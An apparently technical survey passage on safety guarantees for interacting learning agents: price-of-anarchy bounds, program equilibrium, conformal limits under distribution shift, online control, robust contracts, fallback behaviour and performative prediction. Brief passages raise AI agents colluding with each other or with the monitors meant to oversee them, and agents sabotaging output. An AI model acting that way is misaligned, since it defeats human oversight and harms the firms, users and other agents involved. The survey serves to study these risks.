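The bounds above apply to games that repeat under the same conditions. If conditions vary for reasons outside the agents' control, such as the weather, the proof still works when every round is smooth with the same λ and μ. But ordinary regret compares each agent only with a fixed choice, so the bound is relative to the best fixed joint choice, which may be much worse than adapting to each round's conditions. *Prediction-Aware Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adapts the smoothness condition to games with varying contexts.

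When actions also change the state, a deviation now can alter what every agent faces later. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, avoid this problem by assuming that each agent's own state depends only on its own actions, as with robots that move independently but share rewards. Each agent must also act on its own state alone. If the rewards at every step are smooth with the same λ and μ, every Nash equilibrium of the whole game achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best total reward. (The sign of μ changes because agents now maximise rewards.)

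A bound on the price of anarchy that holds at each step separately can fail for the whole game. In one counterexample, two agents each choose A or B once, and their choices determine their states at two later steps. At the first, they receive 2 if they chose the same letter and 0 otherwise. At the second, they receive 1 for each agent that chose B. Taken separately, the worst equilibrium at the first step gives 1/2 of the best reward, and the only equilibrium at the second gives all of it. But because each agent makes a single choice for both steps, they receive a total of 2 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B and 1 if they differ. In the worst equilibrium, each chooses A with probability 3/4, and the average total is 1.75, which is 7/16 of the best.

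If agents share a state, as in the error-correction system, one can define smoothness on total future rewards instead. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhang and Doan, 2022) does this and obtains a bound of the same form for Nash and near-Nash policies. It also gives sufficient conditions on the rewards and transitions. Zhang and colleagues object that smoothness defined this way is hard to check because total future rewards are usually hard to compute.

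Low regret is also harder to achieve. To judge how a different policy would have done, an agent has to know which states that policy would have reached, which depends on the other agents' changing policies. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) study agents that learn separately, without communication or shared randomness. Assuming a conjecture about the difficulty of computing Nash equilibria, they prove that no polynomial-time method lets such agents reach accurate CCE in every discounted Markov game.

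They also give a slower method that works in every such game. In a game with H steps, its error after T episodes is proportional to T to the power −3/(3H + 1). Leaving out constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 20 episodes in a one-step game, 200,000 with five steps and 2 × 10¹⁰ with ten. Discounting helps because the agents can ignore steps far in the future. Even so, one can't assume that ordinary learning leads separately trained agents to a CCE in a long game with a shared state.

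### Agents that can commit or read each other's code

Nash equilibria and CCE assume that when one agent deviates, the others carry on as before, which may be wrong for AI agents. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that AI agents may be better than people at committing to actions, because they could share some of their code or written reasoning. It lists the choice of solution concept as an open problem and says that subgame-perfect equilibrium, for example, may be too narrow. Subgame perfection requires each agent's plan to be a best response from every point the game could reach, which rules out threats that the agent would not want to carry out.

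Commitment can settle which equilibrium occurs. If the car can show that it will maintain its speed whatever happens, the pedestrians' best reply is to wait. If the pedestrians can first commit to crossing, the car's best reply is to stop. But if each commits before seeing what the other has done, they collide.

Agents that can read each other's code can reach outcomes that aren't equilibria of the original game. The two agents that share a server each do better by working fast, whatever the other does. But if each runs the program "work carefully if the other agent's code is identical to mine, otherwise work fast", both work carefully and have a worst-case value of 1.1. An agent that ran any other program would make its partner work fast, and could get at most 1.0. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 as "program equilibrium".

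In the original game, the only CCE is for both to work fast, so a bound that holds for all CCE does not cover what these agents do. The outcome it misses is better in this game, but may be worse in others. Two firms could use the same kind of program to hold their output at the cartel level, with each program threatening to flood the market if the other's code differs. AISI is also concerned about collusion between AI agents and the AI systems meant to monitor them.

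Treating the choice of program as an action in a larger game brings back the selection problem in a worse form. In two-player games, programs can sustain almost any outcome that gives each agent at least its security level, the payoff it could guarantee by itself. A bound that holds for all these equilibria is therefore often little better than the security level. Requiring the programs to match exactly is also brittle, since a difference of one character makes both agents work fast. More flexible programs would have to predict what the other's code will do, which is much harder when that code is a neural network than when it is a few readable lines.

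Trivedi and colleagues question the focus on equilibrium more broadly. They argue that the equilibrium keeps changing and that agents don't have to reach it, so they care more about the process that selects and reselects equilibria. The smoothness bounds partly answer this objection, because they require only that agents have low regret. Where the costs of an agent's alternative actions are known, a monitor could estimate its regret from logs.

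Agents can behave well without having low regret, however. When the two agents with identical code work carefully, each appears to lose 0.1 per round, because working fast against a careful partner yields 1.2. But switching would have changed the partner's behaviour too. A monitor would correctly report that the low-regret bound doesn't apply to them, although both do better than they would at the only CCE. The earlier 50% limit on crash risk still applies, because it covers every joint action, whatever the agents' reasons for choosing it.

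## When the size or kind of disturbance is unknown

The 50% limit on crash risk covers every joint action on the designer's list, but the designer had to write that list and choose a radius of 0.1 for the dynamics. Real designers often know too little to do this. If they know what kind of disturbance to expect but not how large it will be, they can estimate a set from data. If a disturbance has a maximum size but no reliable pattern, the agents can learn to counter it while they run. The hardest disturbances are those the model leaves out entirely, such as another agent taking an action that nobody listed.

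### Estimating a set from data

Conformal prediction uses past data to find a bound that holds for the next observation with a chosen probability, whatever the shape of the distribution. It requires only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the past values and the next one is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition.

Suppose a designer has logged the sizes of k disturbances and wants a limit that the next one will exceed with probability at most α. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out the standard argument, which uses only ranks. Put the k logged sizes and the next one in order. The next one is equally likely to land in any of the k + 1 positions, so the chance that it is among the m smallest is m/(k + 1). This chance is at least 1 − α if

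m = (1 − α)(k + 1), rounded up

The limit is therefore the m-th smallest logged size. With 99 logged disturbances and α = 5%, it is the 95th smallest. If that value is 0.1, the designer can set W = 0.1 in the error-correction system.

A small log may not be enough. The m-th smallest value exists only if m is at most k, which requires

k ≥ (1 − α)/α

For α = 5%, this gives k ≥ 19. With 19 samples, m is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the limit is the largest value in the log. With 18 samples, m is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, rounded up to 19. This exceeds the number of samples, so the guarantee doesn't hold for any finite limit. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 samples, and 0.1% requires at least 999.

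The 5% is an average over all the logs the designer might have collected. With 19 independent samples, about one log in seven gives a limit that the next disturbance has more than a 10% chance of exceeding. A larger log makes this less likely.

The guarantee also covers only one step. If the designer bounds the total risk over 100 steps by adding up the risks of each step, keeping that total below 5% requires α = 0.05% per step and at least 1,999 samples. The designer can instead treat each run of 100 steps as one observation and record only its largest disturbance. Then 19 runs are enough, and the disturbances within a run may depend on one another as long as the runs are exchangeable.

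### How a shift weakens the estimate

Deployment can break exchangeability. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, give a short proof of how much this can matter. Let ρ be the total-variation distance between the old and new distributions. By definition, no event's probability differs between them by more than ρ. For any fixed limit q, the event "the next disturbance is at most q" therefore loses at most ρ of its probability. This holds for every q that the log might produce, so it also holds on average, and the next disturbance respects the limit with probability at least

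1 − α − ρ

If α is 5% and ρ is 10%, the guarantee falls from 95% to 85%. A designer who expects ρ to be at most 3% can restore the 95% guarantee by setting α to 2%, which raises the minimum number of samples from 19 to 49. But if ρ exceeds 5%, no finite limit can guarantee 95%, however large the log is, because the shift could move more than 5% of the probability above any limit.

The designer therefore still needs a bound on the shift, and can't get one from a log of the old conditions. Correia and Louizos point out that total-variation distance is impractical to estimate without knowing the two probability densities. They bound the loss using Wasserstein distance instead, which can be estimated from samples. Their main bound applies to the loss averaged over every α from 0 to 1, so it is less informative about the 5% level. It also needs data from the new conditions, although for classifiers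 these data don't have to include the correct answers.

Total-variation distance can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose the old disturbances were equally likely to be 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 2.00, and every new one is 0.01 smaller. The two distributions share no values, so their total-variation distance is 1 and the bound is useless. But the share of disturbances below any given limit changes by at most 0.01. The largest such change is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) proves bounds that use this distance and gives an example where they support a 90% guarantee even though the total-variation bound is uninformative.

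When conditions drift, recent data are usually more relevant. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives each past observation a weight and bounds the loss by a weighted sum of total-variation distances, so observations from very different conditions do less damage if their weights are small. Suppose a competitor replaced its agent 40 days ago and the designer has 100 daily observations. Giving no weight to the first 60 removes the loss caused by the replacement, but the remaining 40 support an error rate no lower than 1/41, or about 2.4%. (Agents may also react to the limit itself, which a later section covers.)

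A controller can sometimes enforce a set of possible distributions, so that the set doesn't have to be estimated. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) adds a low-level controller beneath a learned policy to keep the distribution of the system's state within a certified Wasserstein distance of its nominal behaviour. The certificate requires no samples, but the method is designed for a single system and needs a known nominal model.

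### Learning to counter the disturbance

Online control drops the probabilities altogether. It assumes only that each disturbance has size at most W, and it measures success by regret. Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances*, extend it to N agents that act on one state:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + B₁u¹ₜ + … + B_N uᴺₜ + wₜ

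Each agent has its own cost, which can change at every step. It knows A and its own Bᵢ, and it follows a disturbance-action policy:

uₜ = −Kxₜ + M₁wₜ₋₁ + M₂wₜ₋₂ + … + M_H wₜ₋_H

The first term is a fixed controller that stabilises the system. The other terms respond to the last H disturbances, and the agent learns the numbers M₁ to M_H while it runs.

If x′ = x + u + w, with K = 0.5 and H = 1, then x′ = 0.5x + w + M × (previous w). When the disturbance w is always 0.1, the fixed controller alone leaves an error of 0.2, but setting M = −1 removes it. When w alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, setting M = 1 removes the error. The best M therefore depends on the pattern of w, which the designer doesn't have to know in advance.

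The state is a linear function of M plus a constant, so a convex cost is also convex in M, and the agent can learn M by gradient descent without getting stuck in a poor local minimum. After each step, it works out what the recent disturbances were, calculates how a small change in M would have altered its cost, and moves M in the direction that lowers the cost. Learning K instead can be harder, because the state after t steps contains products of up to t copies of K, which can give the cost many local minima.

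How well this works depends on what the agents can see. With state-only feedback, an agent sees the state and its own cost. It can calculate how much of the state's movement it did not cause, but it can't separate the other agents' actions from outside events, so it treats both as one disturbance. With aggregate-input feedback, it also sees the combined effect of the others' actions after each step and can subtract it. Barakat and colleagues prove the following bounds on each agent's regret over T steps:

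| Feedback | Conditions beyond convex costs and bounded disturbances | Regret, ignoring logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State-only | Each agent's fixed controller would stabilise the system alone; every agent's actions stay bounded | N²√T |
| Aggregate-input | The fixed controllers stabilise the system both alone and together; all agents use disturbance-action policies | N√T |
| Aggregate-input | The same, and a change in state or action changes the cost by at most a fixed multiple | √T |

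The factor N² appears because the other agents' combined push can grow in proportion to N, and costs may grow with the square of the disturbance. For ten agents over 10,000 steps, the three formulas give 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per step, ignoring constants and logarithms. No method can improve on the √T, even for one agent. It is not yet known whether the dependence on N in the state-only bound is necessary.

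The weakest bound holds however the other agents behave, as long as their actions stay bounded. The two better bounds require every agent to use the same type of policy, which one operator could arrange but competing firms probably would not. All three bounds compare the agent with alternatives while holding the other agents' actual actions fixed, so they don't account for how those agents would have reacted.

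When all agents share one cost that depends only on the state, Barakat and colleagues also bound how far the agents are from equilibrium. If the total change in costs and disturbances over time is bounded, the average squared gap falls in proportion to 1/T. This result requires even more information, because each agent must know how the shared cost responds to everyone's current policy.

### Low regret and safety limits

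The first section gave an example of an agent with zero regret in a system whose error grew without limit. Low regret can allow dangerous errors even when the best policy in the comparison class is safe. If the loss at each step is |x|, a regret of 100 over 10,000 steps averages only 0.01 per step, but it allows |x| to be 10 higher than under that policy for ten steps in a row. The allowance grows with the number of steps, T.

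In the example with K = 0.5, the fixed controller and a cap on M together limit the state. The method of Barakat and colleagues caps |M| at 2 here. If no disturbance is larger than 0.1, the total push at each step is at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, so an error that starts at zero never exceeds 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Without learning, the limit would be 0.2. Learning can therefore lower the average cost while tripling the limit that the designer can guarantee on the error. A designer who needs to keep the error below 0.5 could cap |M| at 1.5, which still allows the values that cancel the steady and alternating disturbances.

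### Why the agents need a stable start

The fixed controller has to stabilise the system before learning begins. If three agents together turn x into −1.4x at each step, an error of 1 grows to more than 800 within 20 steps, perhaps long before they have learned anything useful. The analysis also depends on stability, because each agent evaluates a change in M using only recent history, which is accurate only if the effects of older events fade.

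Each of those three agents is stable alone, so individual stability doesn't guarantee that the group is stable. The state-only bound avoids this problem by assuming that every agent's actions stay bounded, which is itself an assumption about joint behaviour. Barakat and colleagues say that removing it would require something like a small-gain condition. Online control can handle disturbances whose pattern is unknown, but someone still has to show that the agents are stable as a group.

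### What past behaviour reveals

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how well an agent's records can predict what it will do in new conditions. They assume that the agent chooses whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. An observer has seen those effects but can't see the model.

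In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. During training, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure. Among these patients, A always worked and B worked half the time. The AI now treats people who take a second drug that brings everyone to that blood pressure. The records don't show how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure, so A could work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients, and B for between 20% and 80%.

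The AI's model might predict 80% for A and 20% for B, or 40% for A and 80% for B. Both models fit all the past data, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

Suppose instead that 80% of patients had this blood pressure during training. The range for A would then be 80% to 100% and the range for B 40% to 60%, so the observer could rule out B. With these success rates, the ranges separate once the share exceeds two-thirds. In general, if the shift sets a variable to the value z and success is all or nothing, the observer can rule out B in favour of A exactly when

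P_A(z and success) > P_B(z and success) + 1 − P_B(z)

where P_A and P_B are the probabilities observed during training under each treatment. The left side is the lowest success rate for A that fits the data, and the right side is the highest for B.

Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out nothing if all anyone knows is that some part of the environment will change, but not how. Data on the new patients, records from several environments or partial knowledge of the causal structure would narrow the range of possible outcomes, while weaker assumptions would widen it. In the original example, A's success rate could be as much as 0.4 below B's. That bound rises to about 0.55 if the AI's model may differ from the training data by a total-variation distance of 0.1, and to 0.64 if the AI pursues a proxy that agrees with success at least 90% of the time when treatment succeeds.

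The same reasoning applies when another agent's behaviour changes. A company that has tested its agent mostly with cooperative partners can predict little about what the agent will do with a hostile one. Testing it often with hostile partners would narrow the range of possible actions, but only for the kinds of hostility tested. These limits apply to evidence from behaviour, so reliable information about an agent's internal model could reveal more.

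### Contracts for unknown actions

A designer can try to make an agent's choices acceptable even when they are unforeseen, instead of trying to predict them. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies an employer who knows only some of the actions a worker could take. The employer sees only the output and judges each contract by its worst outcome over all possible actions the employer doesn't know about.

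Suppose the worker has a known action that costs 100 and produces 1,500. Under a contract that pays one-third of output, this action earns the worker 500 − 100 = 400. The worker will therefore choose an unknown action only if it also earns at least 400 after its cost, so the worker's pay must be at least 400. The employer keeps twice what the worker is paid, and so gets at least 800 whatever the worker does.

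A bonus doesn't protect the employer as well. If the worker receives 500 for producing at least 1,000 and otherwise nothing, an unknown action that produces exactly 1,000 at no cost is better for the worker, and the employer gets 500. Carroll proves that no single contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. If the known action has cost c and average output y, the best share is √(c/y), and the guarantee is

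(√y − √c)²

In the example, the best share is about 26% and the guarantee is 825.

*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the employer can do better, sometimes by an arbitrarily large amount, by drawing the worker's share of output at random. The gain depends on the worker's options being fixed before the draw. An AI agent that searched for new actions after seeing its contract could remove the gain.

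These guarantees assume that the worst possible output is zero. Suppose that sabotage could instead cause a loss of up to L. Carroll's result still applies if one measures output from the new minimum, and the guarantee becomes

(√(1,500 + L) − √100)² − L

This is positive only if L is below 4,900. Beyond that, no contract guarantees the employer anything, because a contract can withhold pay but can't make the worker cover the loss. Carroll notes that the model is also unsuitable when the worker could gain a lot from a harmful action, such as by stealing all the output.

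AISI argues against excluding actions like sabotage when the agent is an AI, and lists the best mechanism for this case as an open problem. One response is to lower L by limiting the agent's access, such as by capping how much it can spend or delete, but this may also make the agent less useful. A contract also doesn't account for any harm that leaves the measured output unreduced, such as harm to other agents on the same system.

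### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

If nobody can list the possible disturbances or estimate their size, an agent can still try to detect that conditions are unfamiliar and then act cautiously. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut proposes that agents in this situation ask a person for help or switch to a safe fallback action.

The weak point is detecting that conditions have changed. In one experiment Plaut describes, an agent learned a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. By the end of training, it collected the coin about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert whenever it seemed uncertain. Two established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place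 is a subtler change than these detectors usually face.

Two simple rules did best. One had the agent ask for help when it gave no action a high probability. The other had it ask with a fixed probability at every step, so a stuck agent would eventually get help. Plaut points out that the second rule worked only because running to the wall did no harm.

Conformal prediction can set the threshold for such an alarm so that it sounds at most 5% of the time in familiar conditions. The method can't limit how often the alarm misses a shift, because that depends on the shift and on what the detector measures.

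Plaut reports that across 15 language models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, answers to which a model gave higher probability were more likely to be correct, so a low probability is a useful warning sign. Models trained for chat were poorly calibrated, however, and answers given a 90% probability were not correct 90% of the time. In a separate test on 144 simulated tool-use tasks, researchers told 12 models when to quit a risky task. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a 0-to-3 scale, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The test had no control prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not explain the whole improvement.

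There are also theorems about caution. If one of two unfamiliar actions leads to permanent failure, an agent that learns only by trying them can't avoid the risk. But Plaut and co-authors prove that an agent with a mentor can come close to the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even when mistakes are irreversible. Their proof requires that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new state is to earlier ones, and that knowledge carries over between similar states. A second theorem removes the mentor but assumes that a safe fallback exists, that rewards change gradually as states become less familiar, and that each state is drawn independently from the same distribution. The last assumption will usually fail when agents react to one another.

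### When many agents fall back at once

Plaut's agenda explicitly leaves out harm that arises from the interaction of agents that are each safe alone, and fallbacks can cause such harm. Suppose a shared error grows by 5% per step if nobody acts, and ten agents each normally remove 10% of it, which leaves a factor of 0.05. Whether the error keeps shrinking depends on what an agent does in fallback and on how many agents are in fallback together:

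| Fallback action | Number in fallback for which the error still shrinks |
| --- | --- |
| Remove nothing | Up to nine |
| Remove 30% | Up to five |
| Remove 1% | Any number |

Doing nothing is harmless if one agent does it, but if all ten do it, no agent controls the error. With a strong correction, the agents overshoot together. The weak correction keeps the factor between 0.05 and 0.95 in every combination. However, with outside disturbances of up to 0.1, the guaranteed limit on the error rises from about 0.11 when all agents work normally to 2 when all are in fallback.

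Some systems can't tolerate even one passive agent. In an example from Barakat and colleagues, the error doubles at every step unless an agent corrects it, and one of the two agents makes the entire correction. If that agent stops, the error keeps doubling under the other agent's normal policy.

Agents that read the same signal with the same detector are likely to fall back together, because they share its false alarms. One agent's fallback can also trigger another's by changing the conditions the other observes. In Gunter and colleagues' seven-car test, the last car's cruise control switched off only after the cars ahead had amplified a small slowdown into a large one.

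Asking for help has a similar limit. Plaut accepts that it may become impractical when there are too many agents per supervisor. Suppose that 1,000 agents each ask for help about once every 100 hours, and each request takes six minutes to answer. Two supervisors can handle the usual ten requests an hour. If a shared shift makes every agent ask at once, they need 50 hours to answer them all, so the agents' fallbacks must remain safe in combination for up to 50 hours.

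Random delays can prevent agents with a strong fallback from overshooting together, but they don't help when the fallback is to do nothing, because all the agents eventually stop anyway.

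## When deployment changes the data the agents face

A conformal limit is calculated from a log of past behaviour. Once an agent acts on the limit, other agents may react, and the next log will be different. Performative prediction is the study of such shifts, where a deployed model changes the data used to train it and other models next. For example, if one bank tightens its lending rules, the applicants it turns away may go to other banks and change those banks' data too. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework for a single model in 2020. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended it to several competing decision-makers.

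### A market that retrains every month

Suppose several firms make the same product. The price is 30 minus their total output, and making q units costs a firm 2q². Every month, each firm retrains an agent on the latest price z. The agent then picks q = z/4, the output that maximizes the profit zq − 2q² at that price.

If two firms start at zero output, the price is 30, so each then makes 7.5 units. That lowers the price to 15, so each firm cuts its output to 3.75 units, then makes 5.63 and 4.69 in the following months. Each firm's output approaches 5 units, and the price approaches 20.

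With N firms, the distance from the resting point is multiplied by −N/4 each month. With four firms, the swings stay the same size forever. With five, they grow by 25% a month until the firms alternate between making nothing and making 7.5 units each. Every month, each agent is still the best possible one for the data it was trained on.

### Stable equilibrium and Nash equilibrium

Let w list what all the agents have deployed, and let Fᵢ(u; w) be agent i's average loss if it uses u on the data that w produces. A performatively stable equilibrium is a joint deployment w* such that

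w*ᵢ minimises Fᵢ(u; w*) over u, for every agent i

Retraining on the data from w* gives w* again. A Nash equilibrium also counts the effect of each agent's own choice on the data:

wᵢ minimises Fᵢ(u; (u, w₋ᵢ)) over u, for every agent i

With two firms, the stable equilibrium is 5 units each, and each firm earns 50. Either firm alone could earn 52.1 by cutting its output to 4.2, because the price would rise. The firm's data don't show this because they were all recorded at a price of 20. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 4.3 units and earns 55.1.

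Narang and colleagues say Nash equilibria are arguably more informative, but efficient methods for finding them need an extra condition on the game, monotonicity. An agent also has to know how the data would change under a different deployment. Stability is easier to check, because an agent only has to retrain on current data and see whether its model changes.

### The reflexivity matrix

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a stable equilibrium. They make two main assumptions about each agent's loss:

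- **Strong convexity.** On any fixed data, the slope of agent i's loss rises by at least μᵢ for each unit of change in its own deployment.
- **Sensitivity.** If agent j's deployment changes by one unit, the resulting change in the data alters the slope of agent i's loss by at most aᵢⱼ.

In the market, the loss is 2q² − zq and its slope is 4q − z, so each firm has μ = 4. Every a is 1 because a unit of any firm's output lowers the price by 1.

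The reflexivity matrix Γ has the entries Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/μᵢ. It resembles the matrix of gains used earlier for networks, except that its diagonal need not be zero, because an agent's own deployment can change its data too. The proof of convergence has three steps:

1. Take two joint deployments, w and w′, and let u and u′ be agent i's best choices on the data from each. On the data from w, the slope is zero at u, so by strong convexity it has size at least μᵢ|u − u′| at u′.
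2. On the data from w′, the slope at u′ is zero. Changing the data to those from w moves it by at most the sum of aᵢⱼ|wⱼ − w′ⱼ| over all agents j. Therefore |u − u′| ≤ Σ Γᵢⱼ|wⱼ − w′ⱼ|.
3. Each round of retraining thus multiplies the list of gaps between two histories by at most Γ. As with gains, a spectral radius below 1 makes this a contraction, so retraining converges to a single stable equilibrium from any starting point.

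With N firms, every entry is 1/4 and the spectral radius is N/4, so the theorem covers up to three firms.

Below the threshold, the total loss from adjusting is also bounded if each agent's loss function is smooth. Two firms that start at zero output each lose a total of 150 compared with producing the best output for each month's actual price, however long the market runs. Small retraining errors also have a limited effect. If each firm misses its best output by up to 0.1, two firms end up within 0.2 of the equilibrium and three within 0.4.

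The spectral radius describes only long-run behaviour. Suppose two agents each affect their own data with strength 0.5, and agent 2 also affects agent 1's data with strength 10. The spectral radius is 0.5, but an error of 1 at agent 2 can cause an error of 10 at agent 1 that lasts for two rounds before shrinking. Mahrous and Di Pietro found similar temporary growth in a simulation with 100 agents.

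### A ring of 25 agents

Narang and colleagues used a condition that combines the agents' sensitivities into one number. For quadratic losses and data that respond linearly, this number is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Γ, and it must be below 1.

Suppose 25 agents form a ring, and each one's data depend only on the previous agent's deployment, with strength 0.5. An error of 1 at one agent becomes 0.5 at the next and 0.25 at the one after that. When it returns to the first agent, it is about 0.00000003. The spectral radius is 0.5, so retraining converges quickly. The older measure is √(25 × 0.5²) = 2.5, which is too large to guarantee convergence. It could guarantee convergence only for rings of at most three such agents.

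The older measure is higher because it ignores which agents affect which. If each of the 25 agents instead affected all 25, including itself, with strength 0.1, the measure would again be √(625 × 0.1²) = 2.5. The spectral radius of that network is also 2.5, and if all the influences push the same way, errors grow by a factor of 2.5 per round. A regulator who knew only the older measure could not tell the safe ring from this unsafe network.

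### What happens above 1

Mahrous and Di Pietro also prove a negative result about decentralised learners, which are methods by which each agent chooses its deployments using only its own past observations and actions. For every ε between 0 and 1, they construct a system with a spectral radius of 1 + ε in which every such learner accumulates loss in proportion to the number of rounds, T, for T up to 1/(2ε). This limit is 50 rounds when ε is 0.01 and five when ε is 0.1.

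In this system, the equilibrium lies a distance Δ/ε from zero, and a hidden sign determines on which side. The observations are so noisy that the agents can't reliably learn the sign within the period covered. Being on the wrong side causes a loss of at least Δ²/2 per round, and the proof implies an expected loss of at least 3Δ²/16 per round, averaged over the two signs. Sharing observations would not help, because the proof also covers a central learner that sees all of them.

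Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that other systems with a spectral radius above 1 may still be learnable. Their construction also works below this threshold. With a spectral radius of 1 − ε and the same noise, the two possible equilibria are just as far apart, and the same calculation gives the same loss. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, which assumes that agents retrain on exact averages instead of noisy samples. The threshold is therefore sharp for exact repeated retraining, but the negative result doesn't show that it is sharp for learning in general.

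Stronger evidence of difficulty above 1 comes from Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*. They study a single learner, for which Γ is one number, and look for a model that no alternative beats by more than ε on the data it produces. This problem is PPAD-complete, like finding a Nash equilibrium, even when Γ is at most 1 + ε/0.0147. For ε = 0.001, that is about 1.07. It remains this hard with a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly, if each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1. (Without such limits, solving a set of linear equations would be enough.)

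They also prove that a learner may need a number of trials exponential in the number of parameters if it can only try a model and see what retraining on its data would produce. The problem is tractable when Γ exceeds 1 by no more than about ε⁴. The hardness result also applies to groups of learners, because a single learner is a special case of a group. But it concerns worst cases with many parameters. In the five-firm market, anyone who knows the demand curve can find the stable output of 3.33 by solving one equation.

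### Mixtures of past deployments

Some systems have no stable point. Suppose a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is at most 1/2. Every student who gets help graduates, and no one else does. If the model predicts 0 for everyone, they all get help and graduate, so retraining on the latest results changes the prediction to 1. Then nobody gets help or graduates, and retraining changes the prediction back to 0.

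*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses a simplified example of this kind and shows that allowing a mixture of models restores stability. If the school retrains on all past results instead of the latest ones, its predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which approach 1/2. If the school then uses a mixture that picks one of these past models at random, almost no single model would have done better, over a long history, on the data that the mixture produces.

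The theorem holds for any number of agents and any spectral radius. A uniform mixture over the past joint deployments is performatively stable to within the largest average regret of any agent, so it approaches stability if every agent's average regret falls to zero. The losses must be bounded, but they needn't be strongly convex, and the data may respond to deployments in any way, including sudden jumps. In the five-firm market, firms that start at 3 units and retrain on the average of all past prices make 3.75, then 3.28, then 3.32 units as they approach the stable output.

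This generality weakens the guarantee. Like other regret bounds, it covers the average over past rounds, not the models the agents deploy today. To use the mixture from now on, all the agents would have to return to their models from the same randomly chosen round, and competing firms have no obvious way to arrange that. Stability is also tested only against data that the actual deployments produced, so a stable solution can leave better options unused, as it did for the two firms. Farina and Perdomo note that stable solutions are sometimes the worst possible ones.

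As earlier examples showed, low regret doesn't stop a system from running away, and neither does a stable mixture. Suppose sellers always charge 25% more than a model's forecast, and the model retrains on the average of all past prices. A forecast that starts at 1 rises to about 11 after 10,000 rounds and 110 after 100 million. The average regret still falls towards zero, because the forecast rises ever more slowly. The theorem excludes this case because it requires bounded losses. Capping the forecast would bound the losses, but the forecast would still climb to the cap and stay there.

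### From stability to chaos

Agents that adjust their models gradually can avoid the swings of full retraining, but only if their steps are small enough. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study agents that all predict the same outcome, as hedge funds might predict a price. The outcome moves against their combined predictions. Each agent i has an influence λᵢ, and the sum of these influences is the collective influence L.

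The agents use a standard learning rule that shifts weight towards the features that would have reduced their error. With small enough learning rates, and under some technical conditions, they converge to the only stable equilibrium, which in this model also minimises their total loss. But for any fixed learning rate, however small, the dynamics can be chaotic once L is large enough. Uncountably many starting points then lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close to one another and separate again. Piliouras and Yu prove this for models with two features and agents that share one learning rate.

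In their simulation, p is the weight on the first feature, η is the learning rate, and the stable value of p is 0.7. Each step follows

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = log(p/(1 − p)) − 20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7)

Near the equilibrium at 0.7, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). If η is 0.05 and each agent has an influence of 1, this factor is −0.89 for eight agents and −1.1 for nine, so the ninth agent makes the equilibrium unstable. At L = 14, Piliouras and Yu observed chaos. A path that starts at 0.2 then goes to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47 in turn.

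The equilibrium still exists at L = 14, and it attracts nearby paths again if the learning rate is below about 0.03. Full retraining would have a spectral radius of 14 here, so a radius far above 1 does not by itself rule out learning. Even when p is chaotic, its long-run average must be 0.7, because each step changes the left side of the formula by 15(0.7 − p) and that side stays within fixed limits. A monitor that tracked only the average would therefore not detect the chaos.

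Smaller steps also help the five firms. If each firm moves halfway to its new best output each month, the factor changes from −1.25 to −0.125, and the stable output stays the same. But this works only because the firms overshoot. If they reinforced one another with a factor of +1.25, halving the steps would only lower the factor to +1.125, and errors would still grow.

### Recalibrating a planner as others react

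Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, apply performative prediction to vehicles that plan paths around one another. A learned model predicts where the other vehicles will be, and the planner keeps at least a distance q from those positions, where q is a conformal limit on the prediction error. When the planner starts to leave more room, the others move differently, and q may no longer be right. Binny and Dixit therefore repeat the calibration:

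1. Deploy the planner with the current q, which starts at zero.
2. Record new trajectories and find the largest prediction error in each.
3. Calculate a new conformal limit from these errors.
4. Move q 80% or 90% of the way to the new limit, and repeat until it barely changes.

The loop converges if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how far the limit moves when the distribution of trajectories shifts by one unit of Wasserstein distance. The second is how far that distribution shifts when q changes by one unit. If the product is 0.8, each full recalibration leaves at most 80% of the previous gap.

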